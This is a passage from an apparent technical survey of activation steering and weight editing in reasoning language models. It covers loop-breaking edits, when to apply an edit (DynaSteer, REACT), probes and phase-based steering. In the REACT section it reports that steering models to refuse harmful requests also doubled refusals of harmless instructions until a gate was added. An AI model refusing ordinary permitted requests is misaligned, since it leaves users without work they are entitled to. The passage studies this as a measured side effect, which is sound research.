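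Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that Astra's edit is equivalent to steering along u with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They think Astra behaved like a clever researcher who knows the steering literature, and that the idea of native weight editing adds nothing to the explanation. They also note that the researchers' prompt had named looping as a possible problem, though it didn't suggest a fix. They improved on Astra's edit by keeping its direction and training the part that sets the strength.

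The strength of the push depends only partly on whether the solution is looping. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) measured how much the 64 neurons write along u. In layer 15 it was 0.098 in looping solutions and 0.063 in finished ones, and in layer 19 it was 0.129 and 0.091. The neurons therefore push about two thirds as hard on solutions that are going fine as on loops, rather than switching on only when the model gets stuck.

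Barry found a faster way to choose the strengths. He labeled tokens in the small model's own output as looping or productive, then wrote inequalities requiring the edit to push away from u by at least a fixed amount on looping tokens and do almost nothing on productive ones. He used a linear program to find the smallest edit that comes close to satisfying them. This took about a minute, while Astra's search took about eight hours. With Astra's direction, the resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's own edit and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

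### Why made-up examples worked better than real ones

Astra built its direction from a handful of texts it had written itself rather than from the small model's real output. Wang, Hsu and colleagues found that the synthetic texts were substantially more effective. Barry also found an advantage for synthetic texts, but a smaller one. He made a second direction from the model's own solutions, using a simple detector to find repetition, and solved the linear program again. Accuracy with this second direction was 47.8% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% with Astra's, and 65.4% on GSM8K, compared with 69.6%. On IFEval, the second direction was slightly ahead, at 60.4% to 59.7%.

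The benefit probably comes from the pairing. Both texts in a pair contain the same reasoning, so the subject matter cancels out when Astra subtracts one from the other. In real solutions, loops come late and may be more common on hard problems, so a direction built from them also captures position in the solution and problem difficulty. Zhuang and colleagues try to remove this context term afterwards, while Astra's pairs keep most of it out from the start. Similar pairs, with and without a pointless check, might give a better vector for reflection, though nobody seems to have compared this approach with the stability filter.

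### A constant push can break the loops too

Takehi and colleagues didn't compare Astra's edit with ordinary training of an equally small number of weights, but Syed did. Syed had the small model answer MATH training problems without its long thinking mode, rewrote the correct answers in the thinking format, and used them to train only the weights with the largest gradients.

With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4% on MATH-500 in thinking mode. Training 140 weights raised this to 39.0%, and training 139,750 raised it to 45.5%. The choice of weights mattered more for small edits. Training 1,398 well-chosen weights gave 42.9%, compared with 16.3% for the same number of random ones, but training 139,750 random weights gave 43.4%, close to the 45.5% above. Astra's edit is about this size, so changing only 0.016% of the weights is less impressive than it sounds.

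Most of the changes in the 1,398-weight edit were to weights that read from four channels in the first three layers. A channel is a single number inside a layer. These four barely vary from one token to the next, so changing the weights that read from them adds nearly the same vector at every token, which is in effect a constant steering vector. To check this, Syed trained only the weights for those four channels, calculated the vector that the edit should add in each of the three layers, and added those vectors to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model scored 45.8% with the added vectors, 42.7% with the edited weights and 11.5% with neither.

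So an edit that doesn't depend on the state of the solution can also stop the loops. It seems to work by changing the reasoning that leads to a solution, rather than by making the model stop. For solutions that the edited model finished, Syed checked what the unedited model would have predicted at the same point. In 94% of them, it gave the marker that ends the thinking a probability above 50%. The unedited model can evidently end its thinking when a solution is complete, but it hardly ever reaches one.

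These edits seem to add little reasoning ability. With thinking mode off, the unedited model scores 41.0% on MATH-500, close to its score with most of the trained edits and thinking mode on. The edits also didn't carry over to programming. On HumanEval, the model scored 23.8% with the largest edit and 27.4% unedited, a gap small enough to be chance.

Astra's edit has a different effect and needs far more tokens. When Syed ran both edits under the original conditions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and the trained 1,398-weight edit scored 45.7%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's scored 6.7% and the trained edit 39.5%. The median solution took 23,000 tokens with Astra's edit and fewer than 1,200 with the trained edit.

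Combining the two edits gave the best result, 62.2%, when the large trained edit was at half strength. This used about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. At full strength, the large trained edit cut the thinking so short that the combination scored only 49.7%. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and the constant push gets the model to stop once it has finished. The accuracy of solutions that reached an end seems to support this, at 76.8% with Astra's edit and 52.2% with the 1,398-weight one. But only 67.8% of solutions reached an end with Astra's edit, compared with 87.6% with the other, and those were probably on easier problems. Comparing accuracy only on problems that the model finishes with both edits would show how much of the difference is due to the edits rather than to easier problems.

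## Choosing the moment to edit

The methods described so far edit at different moments. Li and colleagues edit at every token of an answer, SEAL at every blank line, DynaSteer at early sentences where the model is uncertain, and He and colleagues only at the first token of the reply. Comparing their published scores doesn't reveal the best timing, because the methods also use different edit directions, strengths and models. A proper test keeps those the same and changes only when the edit happens.

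### The same edit in different places

A rule that edits every token disturbs the model far more than one that edits a few, so *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compares rules using the same vector, strength and budget (the fraction of tokens a rule may edit). On toxicity and emotional tone, picking the tokens whose activations were furthest from the desired behavior worked better than the other rules tested. A variant that also counted how far recent tokens had drifted did best when the budget was small. This approach is harder to apply to mathematics, because nobody has an equally direct measure of how far a half-finished derivation is from a correct answer.

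Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, compared timing rules on mathematics. They trained a small network to tell activations where the model is confident from those where it hesitates, using only next-token entropy as the label. Their edit moves an activation toward the confident side. They applied edits of about the same size, 6% to 7% of the activation's length, at different places in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's solutions to MATH-500:

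| Where the edit applies | Share of tokens edited | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 74.2% |
| Tokens with high entropy | 1.1% | 76.0% |
| Step boundaries | 1.4% | 73.8% |
| Every token | 100% | 74.0% |

Editing at high-entropy tokens solved nine more problems than not editing. The other two rules solved one or two fewer, a negligible difference. High-entropy tokens and step boundaries mostly don't overlap, since only 8.2% of the high-entropy tokens came at the start of a step.

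The nine-problem gain probably overstates the benefit. It comes from one trained network and a larger edit than the researchers had selected using separate problems. With the selected size, the gain averaged 0.47 points across three networks. On all 5,000 MATH test problems, the edit corrected 134 wrong answers and made 86 right answers wrong, a gain of 0.96 points that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0015).

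The comparison also favors uncertain tokens, because an edit that makes the model more confident has little effect where the model is already confident. SEAL's vector is meant to stop the model from starting another check, so a step boundary might well be the right place to apply it. Good timing was also not enough by itself, since random directions applied at the same uncertain tokens lowered accuracy by 0.07 points on average across three models and two benchmarks.

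### DynaSteer's rule

The program calculates next-token entropy from the probability p of each possible next token:

H = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms, H is about 0.06 when one token has a 99% chance and another has the remaining 1%. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 1.10 when three are. Zhang, Ma and colleagues edit this model wherever H exceeds 1. DynaSteer makes the decision for a whole sentence:

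1. The model drafts the next sentence with no edit.
2. The program averages the next-token entropy over the tokens of the draft.
3. It compares this average with a threshold set at the 80th percentile of the entropies in the training data. If the average is no higher, the draft stays.
4. If the average is higher but the solution is already past a preset number of sentences, the draft also stays.
5. Otherwise, the program discards the draft, calculates the push from the current activations, and has the model write the sentence again with the edit switched on.
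6. The new sentence goes into the solution, and the model drafts the next one.

Discarding the draft is called rollback. The program can't calculate a sentence's average entropy until the model has written it, and if the sentence stayed in the text, any mistake in it would stay in the model's context. Zhang, Ma and colleagues roll back a single token instead. When the entropy is high, their program deletes the stored keys and values for the current position and recomputes them with the edit before picking the next token.

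Wang and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-1.7B. The problem asks for the x between 0 and 180 that satisfies

tan 53° · tan 81° · tan x° = tan 53° + tan 81° + tan x°

The model starts to replace the tangents with decimals, which leads to about 45.8. DynaSteer rolls this back, and the new version uses the fact that the product of three tangents equals their sum when the angles add up to 180°. The model then solves 53 + 81 + x = 180 and gets the correct answer, 46.

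Averaging entropy over a sentence can miss the token where the model makes an important choice. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, one with an entropy of 2, where the model chooses between two methods, and 19 with an entropy of 0.1. Its average is 0.195, which is lower than the average of a sentence that has an entropy of 0.3 at every token but contains no important choice. A rule based on single tokens would pick the first sentence. But high entropy at one token can also just mean that the model has several ways of phrasing the same thing.

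The threshold is also crude, because a sentence just above it is edited while one just below it is not. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) instead sets the strength of the edit at each reasoning transition according to the entropy percentile. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) also uses backtracking but triggers it with a classifier applied to the model's activations.

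Rollback requires the model to generate extra text. With DynaSteer, Qwen3-1.7B generated an average of 107 additional tokens per MATH-500 problem and 192 per AMC23 problem. DynaSteer's limits on where to intervene mainly keep the number of extra tokens down and have little effect on accuracy.

### Does the recovery study measure the edit?

Wang and colleagues justify both conditions, high entropy and an early position, by measuring how often reasoning heading for a wrong answer could be redirected to the right one. The recovery rate was 12.3% at low-entropy segments and 58.3% at high-entropy ones. It was 62.9% in the first fifth of the solution and 24.9% in the last fifth. They conclude that mistakes become harder to correct as a solution goes on.

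These differences are large, but they may have little to do with editing. A segment counts as recovered if any rollout from it reaches the right answer, so trying several times raises the rate even if each attempt is poor. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten rollouts, a success rate of 8.4% per attempt gives a recovery rate of 58.3%, and a success rate of 1.3% gives 12.3%.

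Resampling without any edit would also produce both patterns. At a high-entropy segment, new samples differ more from the original, so one of them is more likely to avoid the mistake. At an early segment, the model rewrites more of the solution and has more chances to get it right. The appendix doesn't give recovery rates for rollouts without the edit, which are needed as a baseline. Until someone measures them, the study is much stronger evidence about where a solution can still change than about where steering helps change it.

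DynaSteer has less to gain from resampling because it writes one replacement and keeps it, without checking whether the new sentence is better or less uncertain. If the replacement came from the same unedited model, it would be no better on average than a fresh first draft. Discarding uncertain drafts could still help a little if they tend to be worse than other drafts the model might write at the same point.

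Wang and colleagues didn't test rollback without the edit (α = 0), which would settle how much rewriting alone contributes, but they did test it with a weak edit. On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B scored 69.2% unsteered. At α = 0.3, DynaSteer still discarded and rewrote uncertain sentences, but its edit was only a tenth as strong as at α = 3. It scored 69.8%, or three more problems than the unsteered model, compared with 74.8% at α = 3. Rewriting alone therefore seems to contribute little to the final score, and most of the gain depends on the strength of the edit.

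### One edit in the opening words

The most carefully controlled study of timing, *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), uses a safety task instead of mathematics. To make models refuse harmful requests, such as one for a guide to identity theft, the researchers edited a single activation near the start of the chain of thought, then let the model write the rest without further edits. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters.

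To find a direction, they calculated the mean difference between the activations of safe and unsafe responses at a chosen early token, using one response of each kind for 170 requests. They then trained this vector on 32 of the pairs to make safe continuations more likely and unsafe ones less likely. The training let them use a weaker push. At half the usual strength, the plain mean difference gave 36.1% safe outputs and the trained vector gave 79.6%, but at full strength the two were about equal.

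The main test has 273 harmful requests. A separate model, LlamaGuard, checks the chain of thought and the final answer, and an output counts as safe only if both pass. The researchers number the tokens of the chain of thought from t0, so t2 is the third token.

The first experiment used a separately trained direction for each position. In the 8B model, the share of safe outputs rose by 40.9 percentage points with an edit at t1 and 49.7 at t2, but did not rise with an edit at t3. This could mean that an edit at t3 comes too late. But because the direction changed along with the position, it could also mean that training had produced a bad vector for t3.

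The activation at t3 was easy to steer, but a good vector was hard to learn there. The vector trained at t2 gave a gain of 45.4 points when the researchers applied it at t3, while the vector trained at t3 did nothing at either position. Three more training runs at t3 gave gains of 28.6, −0.5 and 6.4 points, whereas three repeats at t2 all gave about 49.

They then used the t2 vector at nine positions, always at the same size. For each position, the table shows the change in the share of safe outputs, in percentage points, and the word the unedited model most often writes there.

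| Position | Usual token | Vector trained at that position | t2 vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | Okay | +6.4 | +7.8 |
| t1 | , | +40.9 | +55.2 |
| t2 | so | +49.7 | +49.5 |
| t3 | I | 0.0 | +45.4 |
| t4 | 'm | −1.8 | +27.5 |
| t5 | | | +39.0 |
| t6 | | | +8.3 |
| t7 | | | +10.9 |
| t8 | | | +12.2 |

With the vector fixed, the gains stay large from t1 to t5 and drop sharply at t6. This is good evidence that position matters. However, the vector comes from t2, and nobody trained one at t6 or later, where a different vector might work better.

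### What happens after a different opening

The 8B model nearly always begins its reasoning with "Okay, so", so the experiment can't show whether the edit works early in the text or just near those words. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues therefore forced the chain of thought to start with "First,", "Initially," or "First, let me think." and repeated the sweep with the t2 vector.

In all three cases, the best position to edit moved to the fourth token after the forced words, or t5 after the short openings and t9 after the long one. Editing one token earlier gained less than 4 points. The exact peak is less certain, because after "First," the gain was 12.2 points at the fourth token and 12.0 at the fifth. An edit at t9 can work if the model has only just started its own reasoning, so a fixed rule such as "always edit the third token" would fail with a different opening.

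The gains from editing were much smaller than before, at 7.6 to 14.9 points, mainly because the forced words had already raised the share of safe outputs. With no edit, that share was 28.2% with the model's own opening, 64.2% after "First," and 78.3% after "First, let me think." The best single edit with the natural opening reached 83.4%. Adding four words therefore achieved most of that improvement without access to the activations, much as adding "To" did for Sinii and colleagues in mathematics.

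### Nearly all of the effect goes through one word

An edit can affect later reasoning by changing the generated text or the stored keys and values. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that steering briefly at the start, sometimes at a single token, often keeps much of the effect of steering throughout. They did not determine whether this effect persists through the text or through the stored keys and values.

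Zhang, Jiang and colleagues separated the channels for their edit at t2. In one run, the edit changed the next word in 94% of the cases they could compare, always from "I" to "the". They generated 8,676 outputs under four conditions:

- With no edit, the model wrote as usual.
- With the full edit, the share of safe outputs rose by 50.7 points.
- With only the word changed, the program left the activations alone but inserted the word that the edited model had chosen. The gain was 49.6 points.
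- With only the activation changed, the program applied the edit but forced the model to write its original next word. The result was a change of −0.2 points.

Changing the word therefore reproduced about 98% of the gain. "Okay, so the" presumably leads to a phrase such as "the user is asking for", and the model then describes the request, while "Okay, so I" leads it to start on the task. If the edit only has to change one word, that would also explain why its size hardly mattered. Edits from half to twice the usual size gave between 76.6% and 79.7% safe outputs.

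The 98% figure applies only to t2. By t3 the model has usually written "I" already, but the same vector still gained 45 points, so some later word must also be able to redirect the response. When the researchers kept the text fixed, an edit at t2 had a large effect on the model's prediction for the next token and almost none after that. An edit at t1 affected the next two predictions about equally. The second prediction is for the word after "so", so the edit at t1 could be influencing the same choice between "I" and "the" through the stored keys and values.

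Other work on opening words also suggests that the text itself can have a large effect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) tested how well models follow instructions about the form of their chain of thought. Banning "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word, without editing activations, raised the average compliance score from 0.078 to 0.254 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.029 to 0.225 in OLMo-3.1-32B. These models are larger than most in this literature.

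### The safety result and the gate

The edit at t2 raised the share of fully safe outputs from 29.06% to 82.05% in the main comparison, averaged over three runs of the 8B model. On a second set of 450 harmful requests, more similar to the training data, the share rose from 47.5% to 75.0%. A person checked 100 pairs of outputs from the main test and judged 33% safe without the edit and 87% with it.

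Applying the edit to every request made the model refuse more harmless ones. On 500 ordinary instructions, the refusal rate doubled from 5.33% to 10.67%, and the average usefulness score fell from 92.0 to 87.4. REACT therefore includes a gate, a linear classifier trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which uses the activation at t2 to determine whether to apply the edit. With the gate, the refusal rate was 5.40% and the usefulness score was 91.9. The gate triggered the edit on 4.67% of the harmless instructions and on every request in the main harmful set, so it did not reduce the edit's effect on that set.

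The position of the edit is fixed in advance, so the gate doesn't determine when it happens. The gate also doesn't need the chain of thought as input. In a single run, a gate that read only the prompt gave almost the same safety as one that read the chain of thought (78.8% against 79.1%) and fired on fewer harmless instructions (0.8% against 4.6%).

Editing at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, also works fairly well. It reached 71.3% in the main comparison, 10.7 points below REACT. In a separate single run, the two scored 74.4% and 76.9% respectively, too close to tell apart. That run also tested a form of rollback. The program waited until t4, estimated whether the response was becoming unsafe, and if so went back to edit at t2. Rollback scored 73.6%, no better than the direct edit at t2 despite using more information, and it fired on about twice as many harmless requests.

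### Easy to read, hard to change

The result most relevant to steering in general is that the position with the most accurate probe was not the best place to edit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used probes to predict from the 8B model's activations whether its output would be unsafe. On the main set, the AUROC was 0.648 from the prompt, 0.714 from t2 and 0.750 from t4. But the fixed vector gained 49.5 points at t2 and only 27.5 at t4.

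This is expected because each word the model writes gives more evidence of where the response is going, which tends to improve prediction. It also commits the model a little more, so a single edit has less left to change. Once a solution is finished, it is easy to grade, but editing the activations at its last token changes nothing.

The pattern isn't universal, even within this study. On the second set of harmful requests, the AUROCs at t2 and t4 were within 0.001 of each other. The gate's classifiers, which predict whether the request is harmful rather than whether the output will be unsafe, had their best AUROCs at t1 and t2 (above 0.99) and fell to 0.80 at t4. The fixed vector also had its largest effect at t1 and t2. So the best position for reading one property may happen to be the best position for editing, but the only way to find out is to try edits at several positions and let the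 model finish its output.

Even at the same position, a probe's accuracy can also be a poor guide to whether an edit will work. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in the models' training. The probes detected the target property almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.99). But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than random pushes of the same size.

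### From refusals to mathematics

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how the edit in REACT affects accuracy in mathematics or programming. Their harmless instructions are short, general requests, such as rewriting a sentence. Only the three distilled models had very large gains. Qwen3-8B already gave safe outputs about 80% of the time. The best edit raised that rate by 5.9 points in a single run, and an edit at t4 lowered it by 4.8.

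Refusing is also a much simpler change than fixing a derivation. It takes one decision, which the model can make before doing any work and which is the same for every harmful request. Solving an algebra problem takes many decisions, and a sign error might not occur until the tenth line. An edit at the third token can make that error less likely only by changing something general, such as the method or how much working the model shows.

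For that kind of general change, the opening does matter in mathematics. On GSM8K, He et al. delayed an edit to one feature that makes Llama-3.1-8B reason when asked for a direct answer. The effect dropped sharply when the edit began after the first token, and with longer delays it soon almost disappeared. The effect of editing ten features together faded more gradually. Part of the drop occurs because some direct answers are only about three tokens long, so a later edit has nothing left to change.

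*Beyond the Opening* (2026) shows that the first word of the reasoning can influence the length of the solution on GSM8K and MATH. Blocking attention to that word at certain sensitive later positions weakened the effect. Changing the model's predictions at those positions could also make the solution longer or shorter, even when the first word stayed the same. An edit could therefore still work after the first word has been generated.

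"Early" also means different things in these studies. It means about the first six tokens in REACT and the first fifth of a solution in the recovery study, which would be the first 200 tokens of a 1,000-token solution. A program that stopped editing after t5 would miss nearly all the sentences that DynaSteer rewrites.

The edits by Zhang, Ma and colleagues give some evidence about timing later in a solution. They changed the most likely next token at 2.8% to 10.7% of the places where they were applied, compared with 94% for REACT's edit at t2. In one geometry problem that the edit fixed, the change came where the model had to say which angle of a triangle was the right angle. Without the edit, the model named the wrong angle and concluded that a sine was 1. In most of the other fixed problems, the first changed token affected only the wording.

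This fits REACT's finding that a small push can work by changing the outcome of a close choice, but Zhang, Ma and colleagues didn't test whether the new word was enough to produce the gain without the changed activation. The four-condition experiment would also work on DynaSteer. A researcher could give the unedited model the first word that differs in each rewritten sentence, let it continue, and measure how much of the gain remains. If most of it does, choosing the moment to edit in mathematics largely means finding the words that determine whether a solution is correct.

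## Adjusting the edit to the model's progress

An edit that helps a model set up an equation may have no effect, or do harm, when the model is checking its result. Several methods from 2026 therefore change the edit's direction or strength as the solution progresses, or skip the edit. DynaSteer weakens its edit as an activation gets closer to those of correct sentences, but it uses the same set of directions for every sentence it rewrites. The models studied are again small, mostly with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

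### Where the model is in a solution

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) looked for signs of progress in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They told the models to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and recorded the activation at the token just before each marker. For each step number, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the activations before that step from those before all other steps.

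The probe for step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer, and the probe for step 2 reached that level by layer 2. Activations before steps 3, 4 and 5 overlapped in the early layers and separated in later ones. The base model already has this structure, so reasoning training didn't create it.

The probes could be detecting only the numbered format, so Sun and colleagues also had the instruction-tuned model respond without a prescribed format. It still used "Step 1:" in 64.5% of its responses. In the rest, the researchers treated paragraph breaks, list numbers or sentence ends as step boundaries, and the original probes were still at least 84% accurate at their best layers. Probes trained on shuffled step numbers averaged 59%. The markers therefore can't fully explain the probes' accuracy, but position in the text still could. The fourth step comes later than the second in any format,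 so a probe that measured only how much text came before would also pass this test.

### Predicting a wrong answer

The distance the activation moves differs more between correct and incorrect solutions at the end than at the start. Between the first two steps, the activation moves an average distance of 170.1 in correct solutions and 169.8 in incorrect ones. Between the last step and the marker that introduces the answer, it moves 115.0 and 101.6, respectively.

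Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on these late activations to predict whether the answer would be wrong. On GSM8K, its AUROC averaged 0.83 across layers and peaked at 0.87, while classifiers that used only the first two steps averaged between 0.61 and 0.63. Solution length explains little of the classifier's performance. The number of steps predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.65, and the classifier did nearly as well as before when the researchers balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions.

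They call this a prediction in the middle of reasoning, but the late features include the activation just before the answer, after the model has written out all its reasoning. At that point it is too late to prevent the mistake, though a program can still respond by making the model reason further.

The classifier also transferred poorly. Its AUROC fell to 0.73 on MATH-500, to 0.64 on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and to 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the model chose its own format. The GSM8K result is the most worrying because the kind of problem hadn't changed, so much of what the classifier had learned seems tied to the prescribed layout. The step probes transferred far better, so a program could reuse them on a new task but would need to train a new failure classifier.

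### Intervening only when failure looks likely

A classifier like this can be used to choose which problems to intervene on. Sun and colleagues compared intervening on every GSM8K problem with intervening only where the classifier predicted a wrong answer (12.3% of problems). Some interventions inserted text just before the answer. Others edited the activation there, using a vector s that points from the average activation before a step to the average activation before the answer. Subtracting 5% of s makes the model slightly less ready to finish. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the instruction-tuned model.

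| Intervention | Every problem | Flagged problems only |
|---|---|---|
| Insert another "Step" | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| Insert "Let me double-check this step by step." | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| Insert "Wait, let me double check." | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| Insert "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully." | −36.00 | −0.61 |
| Subtract 5% of s, last five layers | +0.45 | +0.76 |
| Subtract 5% of s, middle five layers | +0.38 | +0.76 |

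The researchers highlight improvements of up to 35.4 points over constant intervention. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the gate avoiding damage that constant intervention causes, which not intervening at all would also avoid. Compared with no intervention, the best result is a gain of 0.91 points, or 12 problems out of 1,319.

The gate flagged about 162 solutions, of which 90 were wrong and roughly 72 were correct. Inserting "Step" repaired 26 of the wrong solutions and broke 14 (about a fifth) of the correct ones. If the insertion were equally likely to repair an answer or break one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

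With a better gate that flagged the same 90 wrong solutions and no correct ones, the gain would have been 26 problems, or 2.0 points. The other 64 would still be wrong, because another round of reasoning didn't fix them. REACT's gate could work so well partly because a refusal is an easy repair once the program has detected a harmful request.

Gating matters much less for the activation edit. The model solved five or six more problems when the edit was applied everywhere and ten more when it was gated. The edit is small, so it does little harm to a correct solution even without the gate. The middle-layer version, using the vector from GSM8K, also raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 38.2%, or nine more problems.

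### Pushing a solution back toward a reference path

Sun and colleagues then replaced the single late check with one before every step:

1. They took correct solutions from the training set and recorded the final-layer activation before each step, compressed to 128 numbers with principal component analysis.
2. They averaged these over the correct solutions to get a point μⱼ for each step j. The points form the reference path.
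3. On separate problems, they set tolerances for each step that caught failing solutions while leaving most correct ones alone.
4. During a new solution, the program measures the distance δⱼ = ‖zⱼ − μⱼ‖ between the compressed activation zⱼ and the path, and keeps a running total of these distances.
5. If the distance or the total exceeds its tolerance, the program moves the activation toward μⱼ along the 32 directions in which activations vary most.

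The running total detects slow drift. Suppose the tolerance is 10 for a single step and 30 for the total. A solution at distance 8 for four steps in a row passes every single-step check, but its total of 32 triggers the edit.

On GSM8K problems that the model had answered in six steps, accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.04%. On seven-step problems it rose from 67.69% to 75.38%, and on problems with five steps or fewer it hardly changed. The smallest groups that fit these percentages have 171 and 65 problems, with net gains of 13 correct answers (129 to 142) and 5 (44 to 49). If accuracy on the other problems did not change, these 18 extra correct answers would add about 1.4 points on the whole test, more than any of the gated interventions achieved. At least 97% of the answers that were already correct stayed correct.

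The researchers attribute the greater benefit for long solutions to their drifting further. Another possible reason is that long solutions contain more errors and so give the program more chances to act. Using an average path also assumes that correct solutions resemble each other, which is reasonable for grade-school word problems. But if half the correct solutions to a harder problem used algebra and half used geometry, the average would lie between the two, and the program could push a good solution away from both.

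How the edit works is unclear. The reference path comes from the final layer. If the program also makes its correction there, the correction can act only by changing the next word, as Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector does. The next word at these positions is normally "Step", so the edit might mainly affect whether the model writes another step or moves on to the answer.

Whereas Sun and colleagues use a path, Hou, Li and You (2026) use a region in *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*. They gave a model 300 MATH problems and their answers and asked for concise solutions. At the blank lines between steps, the activations for these solutions clustered together, while those for the model's ordinary solutions scattered around them. They enclosed the cluster with eight flat boundaries in a space of 10 to 16 dimensions. When a new activation at a blank line falls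 outside this region, the program moves it to the nearest point inside and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

The size of the push therefore equals the activation's distance from the region, and an activation inside the region gets no push. Unlike the reference path, the region is the same at every step, so the method responds when an activation is outside the region but doesn't adjust for how far the solution has progressed. Hou and colleagues tested the method on four models and six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations, and the models used 11.8% to 52.8% fewer tokens. The largest accuracy gain was from 26.9% to 39.0%, with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025.

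They also ran SEAL, which adds the same vector at every blank line. With Qwen3-14B, SEAL lowered accuracy on all six benchmarks, by 0.6 to 5.4 points, while their own method raised it on all of them. This suggests that an edit that stops at a boundary is safer than a constant one in a model that already reasons well. But they ran SEAL at its default strength, and it uses a different direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

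### A direction for each phase

The step number is a rough measure of progress. The second step of a three-step solution may be the main calculation, while the second step of a nine-step solution is still setting up the problem. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, therefore divide each solution into relative phases. Their method, PAIR (Phase-Aligned Intra-question Reasoning), sets the number of phases K to the most common number of steps in the training solutions. Step j of a solution with L steps belongs to phase

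b = 1 + round((j − 1)(K − 1) / (L − 1))

With K = 5, the steps of a three-step solution go to phases 1, 3 and 5, and the fifth step of a nine-step solution goes to phase 3.

PAIR also compares solutions only within the same question. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question and, for each phase, trained a linear score s to rank activations from successful solutions above those from failed ones. The training loss for a pair is

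−log σ(s(h⁺) − s(h⁻))

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the successful and failed activations and σ turns the difference into a probability. Anything about the question that affects both scores equally cancels out.

The researchers trained ordinary correctness probes on activations 15% of the way through solutions to many different questions. Across four models, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.68 on GSM8K, 0.66 on MATH-500 and 0.72 on a logic task about putting three objects in order. When the same probes had to rank different solutions to one question, the averages fell to 0.55, 0.51 and 0.52. So early on, these probes mostly detect whether a question is hard for the model, which doesn't help a program decide how to change the activations. Sun and colleagues' classifier also mixes questions, so part of its 0.87 could come from detecting question difficulty, although it reads the activations much later.

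During generation, PAIR adds the direction for the current phase b with strength

λ = min(λₘₐₓ, α · max(0, τ_b − s_b(h)))

The threshold τ_b is the score that a quarter of successful activations fall below. Only that quarter get an unnecessary push, whereas DynaSteer pushes anything below the average correct sentence. Nobody knows how many steps a solution will have while the model is still writing it, so the program has to take the phase from a schedule.

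The researchers tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, applying the edit in one phase at a time and then in all of them. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Where the edit applies | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Logic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 79.3 | 42.0 | 74.6 |
| Phase 1 | 83.3 | 47.3 | 76.0 |
| Phase 2 | 82.6 | 44.7 | 70.6 |
| Phase 3 | 80.0 | 42.0 | 69.3 |
| Phase 4 | 79.3 | 42.7 | 76.0 |
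| Phase 5 | 79.3 | 42.0 | 72.0 |
| All phases | 84.6 | 47.3 | 76.0 |

These figures are consistent with test sets of 150, 150 and 75 problems, so the full method gained 8, 8 and 1 correct answers. The gain on the logic task was small because the method corrected 11 wrong answers but made 10 correct ones wrong.

Editing only in phase 1 gives the full gain on two of the tests, and a gain just two problems smaller on GSM8K. The directions for later phases, which are the point of the method, therefore add almost nothing. Yet ranking generally improves in later phases so, as in REACT, the best place to read the activations isn't the best place to edit them. He et al. edit the final layer, so the edit can act only through the words the model writes, and early words have the most text to influence. It would be worth testing whether an edit in a random direction in phase 1, or a different opening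 phrase, works as well.

### Steering toward progress

SPS (State-conditioned Progress-guided Steering), the method in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, defines progress by what a step achieves instead of where it comes in the reasoning. SPS aims to make a model's attempts at the same problem differ in useful ways. People often sample several solutions and pick the best, but after reinforcement learning a model's attempts tend to follow the same path, so four attempts may all fail the same way.

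To prepare, the researchers ran a model on 200 mathematics problems and found the steps where its next-token entropy was in the top fifth. From each of these points, they sampled 32 next steps. GPT-5.6 labeled each one as making real progress or as wrong, repetitive or pointless. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of these labels, and both accepted 86.5% of them. From the activation of each useful step, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the bad steps sampled at the same point, which gave a direction toward progress.

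They then grouped the starting points into 8 to 10 regions of similar activations, and reduced the directions within each region to 4 to 8 vectors. When the model reaches an uncertain step in a new solution, the program finds the nearest region, picks one of its vectors at random and adds it at every token of that step. Unlike DynaSteer, SPS can choose a single group during a new solution, because it groups the starting activations, which the program has access to.

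The strength depends on how uncertain the model is. With F as the entropy's percentile rank, written as a fraction, and 0.8 as the threshold,

α = 0.5 + 0.5 · (F − 0.8) / 0.2

A step just above the threshold gets a push of 0.5, one at the 90th percentile gets 0.75, and the most uncertain steps get nearly 1.

Two scores measure the effect. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

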